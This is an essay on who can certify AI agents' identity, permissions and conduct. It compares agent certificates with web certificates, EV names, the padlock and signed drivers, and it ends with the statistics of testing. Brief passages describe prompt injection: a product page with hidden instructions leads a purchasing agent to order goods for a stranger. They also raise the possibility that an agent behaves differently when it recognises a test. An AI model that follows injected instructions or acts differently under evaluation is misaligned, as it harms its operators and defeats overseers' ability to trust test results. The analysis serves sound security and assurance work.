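# Who should be trusted to certify that an AI agent behaves as claimed

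## How web certificates work, and why AI agents are being given them

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as buying goods, writing to databases or sending messages, with limited human supervision. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and products for identifying agents, reports that they already run transactions and workflows across company boundaries. A company that receives a request from an unknown agent has to decide whether to believe the accompanying claims about whose agent it is, what software it runs, what it is allowed to do and how it will behave.

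Web browsers use certificates to handle a simpler version of this problem whenever they open a page. A certificate is a signed statement in which one party vouches for a claim about another. An organisation that signs certificates of identity is called a certificate authority, or CA. The relying party is the person, company or program that uses a certificate to decide whether to deal with someone. On the web, a CA usually vouches only that a certain cryptographic key belongs to whoever controls a certain domain name. Several groups now propose, or already sell, similar certificates for AI agents, and some of these would also vouch for the agent's behaviour. Whether anyone should be trusted to sign such a claim depends a good deal on which parts of the web's system also work for agents.

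### Keys, signatures and domain names

Web certificates rely on digital signatures. A program generates a private key, which its owner keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. The owner uses the private key to turn a message into a signature, a short string that depends on the key and the whole message. Anyone with the public key can then check the signature against the message, and the check succeeds only if the matching private key signed exactly that message. With sound algorithms, nobody can work out the private key from the public one in any practical amount of time. A valid signature therefore shows which key signed a message but not who holds that key, so the web uses certificates to link keys to their holders.

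Suppose a shop wants a certificate for its domain, shop.example, and applies to Let's Encrypt, a CA that issues certificates automatically and for free. Let's Encrypt's *How It Works* describes the procedure. A program on the shop's server generates an account key pair, which the CA will use to recognise it, and requests a certificate for the domain. The CA replies with a random string called a token. The program must then publish a value derived from the token and the account key where only someone who controls the domain could put it.

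Let's Encrypt's *Challenge Types* describes two usual places. One is a file at a fixed address on the website, which the CA fetches over the ordinary unencrypted web port. The other is a record in the domain name system (DNS), the directory that translates domain names into network addresses. The website check has to work over an unprotected connection because the shop may not have a valid certificate yet. If the site redirects the CA to an encrypted address, the CA accepts an expired or self-signed certificate there. The DNS check is harder to set up, but the shop can also use it to get a wildcard certificate, which covers all the names directly below its domain.

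Once the CA finds the right value, it treats the account key as authorised for shop.example. The program generates a second key pair, this one for the website, and sends the CA the public half in a signed request. The CA writes a certificate that contains the domain name, the website's public key and a start and end date, and signs it with a private key of its own. No human needs to take part on either side. The creators of the service, in *Let’s Encrypt*, call its validation and issuance "fully robotic", and the same steps now have a published standard, the IETF's *Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME)*. (The IETF, or Internet Engineering Task Force, is the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards.)

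This procedure, called domain validation, establishes only that the applicant controls the domain. In an early draft of the ACME standard, Barnes noted that the CA does not try to verify the applicant's real-world identity. A swindler who registers a domain can therefore get a certificate for it as easily as an honest shop can. For more expensive certificates, the CA also checks the organisation behind the domain, but domain validation was already by far the most common kind when the draft was written.

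When a customer's browser connects to the shop, the server presents its certificate. The browser often has no prior knowledge of the key that signed it, because CAs keep their most valuable private keys offline and do the daily signing with intermediate keys. So the server sends a second certificate, in which the CA's root key vouches for the intermediate key. The browser already holds the root's public key as a trust anchor, meaning a certifier whose signature a relying party accepts without asking anyone else to vouch for it. (Browser and operating system makers choose these anchors through what they call root programs.) The browser then makes three signature checks:

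1. With the root's public key, it checks the certificate for the intermediate key.
2. With the intermediate key, it checks the certificate for the shop's key.
3. With the shop's key, it checks a fresh signature that the server has just made over the data of this particular connection.

The last check matters because anyone can copy a public certificate, but only the holder of the private key can sign the new data. The browser also compares the name on the certificate with the name in the address bar, and the certificate's dates with its own clock. It may also check that the certificate appears in public logs and that the CA has not withdrawn it. If a required check fails, the customer sees a warning.

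### What "the identity of an agent" can mean

A domain name is convenient to certify because it is unique and somebody controls it. Agents are less clearly defined. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines them as AI systems that can plan and execute interactions in open-ended environments. An agent deals directly with the world, whereas a chatbot deals only with its user. It can also adapt to underspecified instructions, which traditional software cannot do. The paper treats an agent as a model plus the components that make it work, such as memory and the code around the model. It defines an agent *instance* as the agent set up for one user, with its own history, tools and memory. Two instances of the same agent can behave differently, so a company might reasonably accept one and refuse the other.

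Take an invented purchasing agent that orders office supplies. Its maker claims four things about it:

- It belongs to company X.
- It runs model M with a listed set of tools and instructions.
- It cannot spend over $500 without human approval.
- It does not disclose card details.

A supplier that has never dealt with company X receives an order from this agent. If the first claim is false, the supplier may never get paid. If the second is false, the results of testing M with those tools and instructions may not apply to the software that placed the order. The third claim helps the supplier judge whether company X will honor a large order. The fourth matters less to the supplier than to company X and its bank, who lose money if a stranger gets the card number. So the relying party depends on the claim, whereas for a web certificate it is nearly always the visitor's browser.

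Even the first two claims are ambiguous, because "the agent" can refer to several things. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four meanings of an agent's identity and warn that confusing them leads to mismatched solutions.

The *model* is the trained artefact, consisting of its weights (the numbers that training has set), its architecture and its training history. It stays the same until someone retrains it. But two deployments of the same model have the same identity in this sense, even if one buys toner and the other answers medical questions. Developers often disclose a model's training, intended uses and test results in a document called a model card, but the card carries no cryptographic guarantee that the model in use is the one it describes.

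The *configured agent* is the model together with its instructions, its persona, the tools it may use and the credentials it holds. People can change all of these. Otsuka and colleagues locate most identity-related vulnerabilities in the configured agent, because an attacker can steal the credentials, abuse the tools or insert hostile instructions into the text the agent reads (a prompt injection) without changing the model.

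The *running process* is a single execution on a particular machine. Thousands of copies of the purchasing agent may run at once, all with the same configuration. A system such as SPIFFE, a standard for identifying programs inside data centres, checks properties of each process and then issues it a short-lived credential. The credential proves that a trusted process is at the other end of a connection, but doesn't guarantee what that process will do next.

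*Delegated authority*, the fourth meaning, is what a person or organisation has permitted the agent to do on its behalf. The agent usually holds this permission as a token issued under OAuth, the standard that lets a user authorise one service to act at another without sharing a password. Each further delegation is supposed to narrow the permission. If the purchasing agent starts a sub-agent to compare prices, the sub-agent might be allowed to read catalogues but not to spend money. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for checking a chain of delegations. They also concede that this meaning is not quite the same kind of category as the other three, since a model, an agent or a process can each hold a delegated permission.

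The claim that an agent belongs to company X is mainly about delegated authority, while the claim that it runs model M with listed tools and instructions is about the model and the configured agent. A credential for the running process can help tie both claims to the software that placed the order, but only if the issuer checked the relevant facts.

### Where the standards stand in late 2026

Most organisations do not yet give agents their own identity. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% treat agents as independent identity holders, and 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which work roughly like a password shared between programs. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards institute, describes how people also give their own credentials to their agents. A service then cannot tell the user's actions from the agent's, and an investigator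 cannot either when something goes wrong. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it.

NIST considers SPIFFE and OAuth a workable starting point within a single enterprise. The problem is harder for consumer-facing services, which have little control over the identity of visiting agents and may struggle to tell an agent from a person. The supplier in the example is in a similar position.

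Official interest has grown quickly over the year. In February, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked, among other things, whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only as long as a task, and whether its identity should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. The paper drew over 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026). In August, Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said that the government lacked a unified system for identifying AI agents across its agencies (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026). NIST's August post dealt mostly with bad practice and promised that principles would come later. The next instalment, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), was published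 on 27 October.

Protocols that two strangers could use with each other are further behind. In April, Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards and policy documents and rated only one entry, SPIFFE together with the IETF's related work on workload identity, as ready for production. That entry covers identity but not authorisation. At IETF 127, the standards body's meeting in San Francisco in late 2026, participants were still discussing what an identifier should refer to. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, recounts a joint session of the OAuth and workload identity groups on the difference between a piece of software and a particular running instance of it. She admits that people in her field have not always drawn this distinction precisely. She also doubts that every service needs to identify the agent at all, because knowing which software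 makes a request reveals little about whether to allow it, and an agent can prove its authority to act without revealing who granted it. She worries that identifiers for agents would let services link a person's activities across contexts, much as web tracking technologies do, but with more insight into what the person was trying to achieve.

Some proposals already include more than a name in the credential. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes giving each agent a short-lived identity bound to verifiable claims, such as the signature of its current code and model, and having systems validate those claims every time the agent performs a critical operation. Such a credential would address the second claim about the purchasing agent as well as the first.

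### Certificates for more than identity

Chan and colleagues had sketched a more ambitious version the year before. They distinguish *identity binding*, which authenticates a person or company and links that identity to an agent or its actions, from *certification*, which provides assurance about the agent's operation, behaviour or properties. They define certification infrastructure as tools for making, verifying and revoking certificates for agents. Verifying includes checking both that the claims are true and that the certificate belongs to the agent one is dealing with. They compare this to the web, where sites use certificates to make claims to visitors about domain ownership.

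Their sample claims go far beyond domain ownership. A certificate might list the tools an agent can access, its capabilities after any modifications since training, or how much autonomy its user has authorised. It might also describe how the agent handles sensitive information, for instance by deleting it after use, which is close to the purchasing agent's fourth claim. The certifier, meaning anyone who signs a claim about an agent, could be the user, the company that deploys the agent or an outside auditor.

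One reason to build this system is to let strangers deal with each other. Another is to put pressure on agent makers. If suppliers accept orders only from agents certified to have some desirable property, makers have a reason to build that property in. Chan and colleagues compare this with the way browsers flag websites that lack encryption. An auditor could also certify after a transaction that an attacker had injected instructions into an agent, which might give the parties grounds to undo the transaction.

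A relying party can sometimes do without certification by checking the work itself. Chan and colleagues give the example of a programming agent whose code the customer can test, however reliable the agent is in general. Similarly, the supplier could require payment before shipping, and would then have less reason to care about the $500 limit. Company X can't protect the card details this way, because it could only observe a leak after the damage was done.

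Chan and colleagues argue that a certificate should contain only claims about what people can feasibly know about the agent. They doubt that anyone can yet put useful bounds on whether an agent will *ever* violate a safety constraint. A certificate could create a false sense of security where no meaningful guarantee is possible.

They also leave the central design choices as research questions, beginning with who should make each claim and how to verify it. For a domain name, the applicant claims control and proves it by publishing a token, usually within minutes. Nobody has an equivalent token for "does not disclose card details", which a developer could publish only if the agent kept those details private.

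They also ask how to tell that a certificate matches the instance at the other end. On the web, the fresh signature in the browser's third check establishes this. But an agent's key still produces valid signatures after someone has swapped the model or rewritten its instructions, so possession of the key is little evidence for the second claim and even less for the fourth. They ask when a certifier should revoke a certificate, and point out that claims about an agent's future behaviour could become outdated the longer it operates. They also ask what oversight certifiers need, how certification would fit with existing auditing, and what recourse people should have when a certificate turns out to be wrong.

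## How a claim about behaviour differs from a claim about identity

Control of a domain is unusually easy to certify. When Let's Encrypt checks shop.example, it only has to test whether the applicant can put a file on the site today. Publishing the token supplied by the certificate authority (CA) is itself an exercise of control, so the CA does not have to infer control from other evidence. The result is yes or no, and a second CA can repeat the check with its own token and expect the same result. The domain's owner also knows whether they asked for a certificate, and has good reason to complain if a stranger obtained one, since the stranger could use it to impersonate the shop.

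Claims about AI agents share these five features to very different degrees.

### Four kinds of claim

"It belongs to company X" is an identity claim, which is about who holds a key or who is responsible for an agent. "It runs model M with a listed set of tools and instructions" is a configuration claim. The $500 rule is an enforced limit if software outside the model imposes it, such as a payment service that blocks larger orders until a person approves them. If the rule exists only as a sentence in the agent's instructions, it is a conduct claim, which is about what the agent will or will not choose to do. "It does not disclose card details" is also a conduct claim.

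| Feature of domain control | Identity: belongs to company X | Configuration: runs model M with listed tools and instructions | Enforced limit: cannot spend over $500 without approval | Conduct: does not disclose card details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is a fact about the present | Yes | Yes, until someone changes the setup | Yes, while the software is in place | No |
| The test is the thing claimed | Partly | Only with evidence from the machine itself | Nearly | No |
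| The answer is yes or no | Yes | Yes, if the list is exact | Yes, once "spend" has a definition | Often a matter of degree |
| An outsider can repeat the check | Yes | Not without access | With a test account | The tests, but not the whole claim |
| Someone knows the truth and has reason to complain | Company X | The maker knows but has no reason to complain | Company X, after a breach | Often nobody |

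The identity claim is the one most like a claim to control a domain. Company X either accepts responsibility for the agent now or it does not. A certificate authority (CA) can test part of this directly by asking the applicant to publish a token on company X's domain. It has to use company registers, phone calls and signed forms to infer that the domain belongs to the registered company of that name and that somebody with authority there approved this agent. A second CA can check the same records. If a stranger gets a certificate in company X's name, company X will want it withdrawn as soon as it finds out.

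A configuration claim also has a yes-or-no answer if the list specifies exact versions. But one edit to the instructions can make it false an hour later, and the supplier can't see the edit. As Otsuka and colleagues put it, current mechanisms authenticate the container (a token or a certificate) but not the content. Google's A2A protocol, for example, lets an agent publish an "Agent Card" that lists its skills, but the operator writes the card and no third party confirms it. Hardware can sign a report of what program is running, which outsiders could then check. Without such a report, only the maker is sure to know that the list is false, and the maker benefits from the certificate.

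The enforced limit also has to hold for future orders, but a certifier can check that now. It needs to know whether every payment passes through the software that blocks large ones, and whether that software works. Trying to place a $501 order tests the claim almost directly, but it tries only one way to pay, and the agent might have another. Someone must also define "spend", because five orders of $499 may or may not break the rule. An outsider can repeat the test if company X provides a test account. After a breach, company X will see the payment on its bank statement and complain to the maker.

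The claim about conduct is harder to certify because testers can't list every situation it covers. "Does not disclose card details" applies to every web page, message and supplier's request that the agent will ever meet, including tricks that nobody has invented yet. One leak refutes the claim, but a thousand trials without a leak are evidence mainly about situations like those tested. Otsuka and colleagues also note that the same prompt can produce materially different actions on successive runs, so two honest testers may disagree. They are likely to measure a rate of leaks, and they first have to agree on what counts as a leak, since the agent must give the card number to a payment page to do its job.

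There is also no one who can check a claim about an agent's behaviour the way a domain's owner can check a claim about who controls the domain. The agent's maker does not know whether it will leak data next month. A cardholder whose number is used in a fraud may have used the card in dozens of places and be unable to tell which of them leaked it.

A web certificate can also become wrong after it is issued, because a domain can change hands the day after the certificate authority signs. But the authority can repeat its check and find out who controls the domain now. No check can establish how an agent will behave, even on the day of signing.

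### Company names and "Stripe, Inc"

Certifiers have long certified more than control of a domain. For an extended validation (EV) certificate, a certificate authority (CA) also checks the legal entity behind a website. The *Latest Extended Validation Guidelines* (2026) from the CA/Browser Forum, an association of CAs and browser makers, require the certificate to identify that entity by name, business address, place of incorporation and registration number or similar details.

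The guidelines state that EV certificates focus on the identity of the subject "and not on the behavior of the Subject". The certificates give no assurance that the company is actively doing business, complies with the law, deals honestly or is safe to do business with. Even the CA's own warranty is about procedure, namely that the CA followed the guidelines in issuing the certificate and verifying its contents. Yet the guidelines also list helping to establish a business's legitimacy and to combat phishing among the secondary purposes of EV, so a customer could easily take the certificate as a recommendation.

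In 2017 Ian Carroll showed that even a certified identity could mislead. He registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and obtained an EV certificate for it, although most people associate that name with a payment processor incorporated in Delaware. Willison (2017), in *12th December 2017*, put the cost at $100 for the company and $77 for the certificate. The process took less than an hour of Carroll's time, according to his account quoted in Bram.us' *Extended Validation Is Broken* (2018). Apple's Safari browser then displayed "Stripe, Inc" instead of the site's address.

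Nothing in the certificate was false. Helme argued in *The power to revoke lies with the CA* that the CA had issued it properly, because registered company names are not globally unique and Carroll controlled the domain. The CA certified that a Kentucky company of that name ran the site. A visitor would probably have taken the company for the Stripe they knew, and could easily have gone on to assume that their card was safe there.

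The CA, Comodo, revoked the certificate in March 2018 and then reversed the decision. Sectigo's *On Comodo CA’s Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate for Kentucky-based Stripe* (2018) gives the company's account (Sectigo is Comodo CA's later name). An employee had applied the rules against misleading certificates, on the grounds that Carroll chose the name for its potential to confuse and had posted an image of what looked like a copy of the real Stripe's site. Senior management reviewed the case, found no known attempt to deceive, apologised, and promised new training on the "deceptive, criminal, or harmful use of colliding identities".

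A certificate authority whose certificates give no assurance about behaviour still had to judge a customer's behaviour, and its staff reached opposite conclusions about the same facts. People are much less likely to disagree about whether a token appears at a web address.

DigiCert (2018), a competing CA, already compared each new EV request with a table of its earlier certificates and contacted the existing holder if the names matched. It admitted that its dispute process was not well defined, and that the researchers who sought certificates in the names of Stripe and Cloudflare could legitimately obtain them. Browser makers eventually stopped giving EV certificates prominence. Hunt, in *Extended validation certificates are really really dead*, quotes Mozilla's complaint that no change had addressed the problem of colliding names in the 18 months since it was demonstrated.

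### The padlock

For years most browsers showed a padlock beside the address of any site with a valid certificate and an encrypted connection. The padlock meant that others on the network could not read or alter the traffic. It did not show whether the site's operator was honest.

In *It builds trust with the customers*, Google researchers von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark tested what people took the browser's padlock icon to mean. They surveyed 1,880 Chrome users in the United States. Each participant rated an unfamiliar online shop from pictures that showed a padlock, a neutral settings icon or no icon near the address, and then chose from a list the meanings they attached to the padlock. Only 11% expected a secure connection and nothing more. A further 59% expected a secure connection along with other protections, and 30% expected only other things, such as protection from phishing. About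 half (51%) thought the padlock meant it was safe to enter data on the site.

People who held these beliefs also tended to say they were more willing to buy. Among those who saw the padlock, 89% of the people who mentioned it when explaining their rating said they would probably have continued with the order, against 63% of those who did not mention it. People who notice padlocks may differ from the rest in other ways, which could explain part of that gap. Comparing the versions of the shop is more reliable, because the researchers assigned them at random and changed only the icon. With the padlock, 74% said they would probably have continued, against 53% with the settings icon and 50% with no icon.

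The researchers caution that a survey may prompt people to think about the padlock more than they would while shopping, and no money was at stake. But they cite an earlier experiment by Ma and colleagues, in which more participants entered passwords on phishing sites when the browser showed signs of encryption.

More precise wording may not fully solve the problem. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues also showed participants Chrome's information panel, which displayed the words "connection is secure". This reassured the participants who had worried about a missing padlock, even though the panel contained no information about whether the shop would deliver the goods.

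In 2019 the FBI advised the public not to trust a website just because it had a lock icon, according to iTnews Asia's *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*. Most phishing sites had one too. In 2023 Google announced that it would replace the padlock in Chrome with a settings icon, and Thurrott quotes its explanation that misunderstandings of the lock were "pervasive". The certificate system had worked as designed, but millions of people had taken a correct claim about the connection as a claim about the business behind the site.

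### Signed software

Software makers use certificates too. A publisher signs a program, and Windows can then check which publisher signed it and whether anyone has altered the file since. The signature by itself is no evidence that the program is harmless, but security software has often treated it as such. Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, in *Certified Malware*, a study from 2017, observed that antivirus programs often skip scanning signed files. They found 325 samples of signed malware, and 189 of these had valid signatures, according to Security Affairs' *Malware signed with stolen Digital code-signing certificates continues to bypass security software*. (The remaining 136 carried malformed ones.)

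In May 2026 Microsoft disrupted a group it calls Fox Tempest, which charged other criminals $5,000 to $9,000 to sign their malware. The Hacker News (2026) reports that customers uploaded their files to a website and received signed versions disguised as familiar programs such as Microsoft Teams and AnyDesk. The certificates came from Microsoft's signing service and were valid for only 72 hours, according to Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026). The group very likely used stolen American and Canadian identities to pass the identity check. It created over a thousand certificates, and Microsoft has revoked over a thousand it attributes to the group, according to a Microsoft report quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft takes down 'Fox Tempest' cybercrime service*.

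The identity claim was false in these cases, so a better identity check would have helped. But the criminals' customers were paying for what people and programs inferred from that claim. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) explains that the signed malware was more likely to be opened by victims and to pass security checks. A criminal who signed malware under his own name would also have had a valid signature.

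Signing comes closer to a claim about behaviour when the signer tests the software first. Microsoft does this for many drivers, the programs through which Windows operates devices such as graphics cards. Many drivers run in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where malicious code can do great damage. According to Microsoft (2021), by the end of 2021 kernel drivers had to pass compatibility tests and a malware scan, and their publishers had to prove their identity with an EV certificate.

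That June, the German antivirus company G DATA had found a malicious driver that Microsoft had signed. G DATA's *Microsoft signed a malicious Netfilter rootkit* (2021) reports that the company's alert system first flagged the detection as a possible false alarm because of the signature. The driver redirected traffic from a list of internet addresses to a machine its operators had chosen. It fetched the list from a server after installation and could replace itself with a newer version.

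Microsoft's *Investigating and Mitigating Malicious Drivers* (2021) confirmed that someone had submitted the driver through the company's hardware compatibility programme. Microsoft suspended the submitter's account and found no evidence that its own signing certificate had been exposed. The damage seems to have been modest. The operators wanted to fake their location in online games in China, and they could install the driver only if they already had administrator rights or persuaded the user to install it.

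Still, the signature was genuine and the signer ran a testing programme. Microsoft had certified that a submission met the programme's requirements, but anyone who trusted the signature took it to mean that the driver was safe to run. Part of what the driver did depended on instructions that its operators could change after the tests. Similarly, a purchasing agent's behaviour can depend on what it reads on a supplier's web page, which the supplier can change after the agent has been tested. Trend Micro's *Hunting for a new stealthy universal rootkit loader* later described another malicious kernel driver signed directly by Microsoft, and called this kind of attack frequent.

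Microsoft's signature on a driver can mean different things, as its documentation explains. Tested drivers have passed checks of reliability, security and performance. Under attestation signing, the manufacturer only affirms that it has completely tested the driver, and Microsoft signs without seeing test results, according to its *IHV attested signing service*. Microsoft's *Driver signing offerings* explains that such a signature indicates that Windows trusts the driver, but that there are "no assurances about compatibility or functionality". Microsoft now restricts this option to testing.

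An older Microsoft scheme let outside certificate authorities issue certificates to driver publishers. Windows "trusted" the drivers in the sense that it would load them, but Waxman (2026) says in *Advancing Windows driver security* that the scheme came with "zero assurances" about the security and compatibility of the code. Microsoft ended the scheme in 2021 but did not begin removing Windows' default trust in most of the drivers it had covered until April 2026.

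### "Verified" and "Trusted" in a draft certificate for agents

A proposal for agent certificates uses the word "trusted" in much the same way. *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) adds a block of information about an agent to X.509, the standard format for web certificates. The block includes the agent's owner, the platform that manages it, a list of "capabilities" and a trust level from 0 to 4. The version of 31 July is an individual submission to the IETF by Raza Sharif of CyberSecAI, a London company, and had no formal standing there when it appeared.

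| Level | Basis for the level | Examples of permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0, Unknown | The agent has a certificate but no verified trust relationship | Read, list, monitor |
| 1, Registered | A platform has registered the agent and someone has verified its identity | Search, summarise, notify |
| 2, Verified | Further checks, which may include sanctions screening, validation of the owner or checks of company policy | Send messages, create and update records |
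| 3, Trusted | The owner has explicitly authorised financial and other high-value actions | Pay, purchase, approve purchase orders |
| 4, Critical | The owner has authorised irreversible or high-impact actions, each subject to human approval | Delete, deploy, make large payments |

An agent can reach any of these levels without anyone having watched it work. "Verified" means that checks were done, mostly on the owner, and "Trusted" means that the owner has granted a permission. A new agent that nobody has tested could therefore qualify as Trusted on its first day, and an agent that leaked card numbers last week could stay Trusted if its owner still authorised it to make payments.

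This is consistent with the draft's definition of a trust level as the "degree of autonomous authority granted to an agent". Still, after the experience with the padlock, it seems unwise to call that authority "trust". The word won't affect the programs that process these certificates, because they will compare numbers. But people will write the rules for those programs, and a purchasing manager who sets the minimum at "Trusted" may well believe that somebody has examined the agent's record.

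The capabilities are permissions too, with names such as "pay" or "send_message". The CA must check that each name uses only lowercase letters, digits and underscores, up to 64 characters, but it need not check that the capabilities are correct. The draft leaves that to the platform and the relying party. The CA's firm duties are about identity. It must verify that an authorised platform made the request for the claimed owner and that the owner controls the relevant domain. It should also verify the organisation through existing procedures such as extended validation, so an agent certificate for "Stripe, Inc" could have the same problem as Carroll's.

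The draft's closest equivalent to a behavioural check is a separate category called "Extended-Agent-Validated", for which the CA performs "extended due diligence" on the agent, its operator and its operating context. That might include testing, but the draft does not define what the diligence involves.

Only the first of the hypothetical purchasing agent's four claims fits the format fully, because the certificate can name company X as the owner. The draft reserves an identifier for the agent's model but doesn't describe how to check which model is running. It lists "large_payment" as an action that needs human approval but has no field for the $500 figure. It also has no place for a claim about card details.

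Sharif's own sample certificate is also for a purchasing agent, a "procurement-bot" at Samsung Electronics. Its capabilities include "purchase" and "approve_po" (approve a purchase order), but its trust level is 2, and the draft reserves both actions for level 3. A supplier that followed the rules would refuse the agent's orders, while one that checked only the list of capabilities would accept them. The error is easy to correct, but it shows that a certificate with a valid signature can still contradict itself about what an agent is permitted to do.

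### The case for certifying permissions

One good reason to build agent certificates around permissions is that a relying party can enforce them. Under Sharif's rules, the supplier's software checks the chain of signatures, the dates and whether the CA has revoked the certificate. It then compares the agent's trust level with the minimum for the requested action and looks for that action among the agent's capabilities. If any check fails, it must refuse the request, so even an agent that behaves badly can't buy from this supplier without permission. The software can run these checks before accepting the order, without predicting anything about the model.

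Permissions also share most of the features that make domain control easy to certify. They concern the present, each can be checked with a yes-or-no question, and company X knows what it granted. If someone obtained a certificate that gave company X's agent more authority than the company had approved, it would have good reason to complain. The supplier has nothing comparable to enforce in a claim about conduct, so a certificate that leaves conduct out at least doesn't claim more than its signer knows.

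However, the draft forbids a relying party from trusting another organisation's assertions about trust level or capabilities unless the relying party has explicitly set up that trust beforehand. A supplier that has never dealt with company X could confirm that the certificate is valid but would have no basis for using the trust level it states.

Permissions also don't distinguish good uses of an authority from bad ones. Otsuka and colleagues describe the "confused deputy" problem, in which an attacker's input causes a correctly authenticated agent to use its privileges on the wrong target. For example, the purchasing agent might read a product page with hidden instructions and order $400 worth of toner for delivery to a stranger. Every check would succeed because the certificate is valid, the agent has permission to purchase and the amount is below the limit. The supplier is even less able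 to stop the agent from sending a card number to a third party, since that message never passes through the supplier's systems.

Company X can sometimes remove the need for a conduct claim by redesigning the system. Otsuka and colleagues describe "token vaults", which keep a credential away from the agent and give it only a reference. When the agent needs to act, the vault can make the outside call itself. If company X stored the card number this way, the agent would never have it and could not disclose it, whatever a stranger asked. Company X could then replace the claim "does not disclose card details" with an enforced limit, "has no access to card details", which a certifier could check by inspecting the vault and its connections to the agent.

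This works for a secret the agent can do without, but many kinds of conduct depend on abilities the agent needs for its job. The sample certificate for the procurement bot lists "negotiate" as a capability, and that permission covers both an agent that bargains honestly and one that invents a lower offer from a competitor.

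## How far testing can support a claim about behaviour

A certifier who wants to know whether an agent negotiates honestly, and not merely whether it has permission to negotiate, has to test it. Several researchers argue that testing can never justify an open-ended claim about conduct. Put together, their argument has three premises:

1. The claim covers every situation the agent will meet, and nobody can test them all.
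2. A clean test record limits the failure rate only in situations like those tested, and never brings the limit down to zero.
3. An agent may act differently when it recognises a test, so its record may be a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

On this view, a certifier who signs the statement "does not disclose card details" cannot know that it is true. All three premises are true, but how much they rule out depends on exactly what the certifier signs.

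### Situations that nobody tested

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) gives the strictest version of the argument, a proof that no checking procedure can be *sound*, *complete* and *tractable* at once when the system has to behave well over an unlimited range of inputs. A sound procedure never certifies a bad system, a complete one never rejects a good one, and a tractable one has a running time that grows only moderately (as a polynomial) with the size of the system.

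Suppose a program takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above some threshold, and 0 otherwise. The program counts as good if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the range, so its threshold can be at most 0.05. A program with a threshold of 0.04 is good and one with a threshold of 0.06 is bad, but they differ only on numbers between those thresholds. A tester who never tries one of those numbers sees identical results and has to give both programs the same verdict. The tester therefore either certifies a bad program, which makes the test unsound, or rejects a good one, which makes it incomplete. More tests make the untested gaps smaller, but n tests always leave one at least 1/(n + 1) wide, and the boundary between good and bad may lie inside it.

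A tester who knows that the program has a single threshold needs only one test, at 0.05, to tell the good program from the bad one. Engineers rely on this kind of knowledge when they approve a bridge without driving every possible lorry across it. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a language model turns a supplier's message into an action.

Agarwal also proves that checking a neural network's behaviour is NP-hard, even for a checker that can read every number inside the network. This means that all known methods take impractically long in the worst cases. For systems that can carry out any computation, no method works at all, but Agarwal notes that today's language models do not strictly belong to that class because they have fixed context windows and finite precision. Großmann (2026) uses these results in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* to argue that certifying a system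 across open-ended use is generally infeasible. He also points out that the results describe the worst case, so a particular restricted system may still be easy to verify.

Agarwal also shows that any two of the three properties are achievable together. Existing tools can prove in reasonable time that a neural network behaves correctly over a bounded range of inputs, but they prove nothing about inputs outside that range. They are therefore sound and tractable, but incomplete. Company X can accept this, because a false certificate would hurt it more than a good agent failing to get one.

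The purchasing agent reads free text written by strangers, so it would be hard to define a bounded range that covers its job. A certifier can instead accept a small, stated risk of being wrong, which Agarwal's definition of soundness does not allow. If a 5% risk of error either way is acceptable, even a tester who knows nothing about thresholds can tell the two programs apart with about 1,300 numbers drawn at random.

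### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a certifier runs the purchasing agent n times, each time in a situation drawn at random from a defined collection, and the agent never discloses the card number. Let p be its true failure rate, the share of such runs in which it would disclose the number. The chance of passing one run is 1 − p, and if the runs are independent, the chance of passing all n is (1 − p)^n.

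The certifier now picks a small number α, usually 0.05, and rules out every failure rate that would have made a clean record less likely than α. The highest rate it cannot rule out is the one for which (1 − p)^n equals α. Solving for p gives

p = 1 − α^(1/n).

If an agent passes all n independent tests drawn at random from a set of tasks, its failure rate on those tasks is at most 1 − α^(1/n), with confidence 1 − α. For 95% confidence and large n, this limit is very close to 3/n.

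| Passes without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures per million actions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 600 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

(The same formula appears in Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, for a different purpose, namely checking whether an agent ran the model it declared.)

Even after five thousand tests without a leak, an agent could still leak in up to about 600 of every million purchases. Großmann stresses that rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times. Ruling out a rate above one leak in a million would take about three million test runs without a single leak.

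The 95% confidence also depends on the certifier counting every attempt, including failures. An agent that leaks once in 100 runs has a chance of just under 5% of passing 300 tests, so a maker with twenty such versions could submit them all and expect about one to pass. If a maker secretly repeats failed runs until the record is clean, the tests give no valid bound on the leak rate.

Test runs may also not be independent. If a tester rewords one trick 300 times, the agent may resist every version or fall for all of them, so the 300 runs may provide little more evidence than a few would. The bound applies only if situations come up about as often in use as they did in the tests. That is a reasonable assumption for ordinary mistakes, such as ordering the wrong toner, but not for fraud, because a fraudster can search for the one message that works and then send it every time. A low failure rate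 under simulated attack shows that the testers found it hard to trick the agent, but it does not predict how often a determined attacker will succeed.

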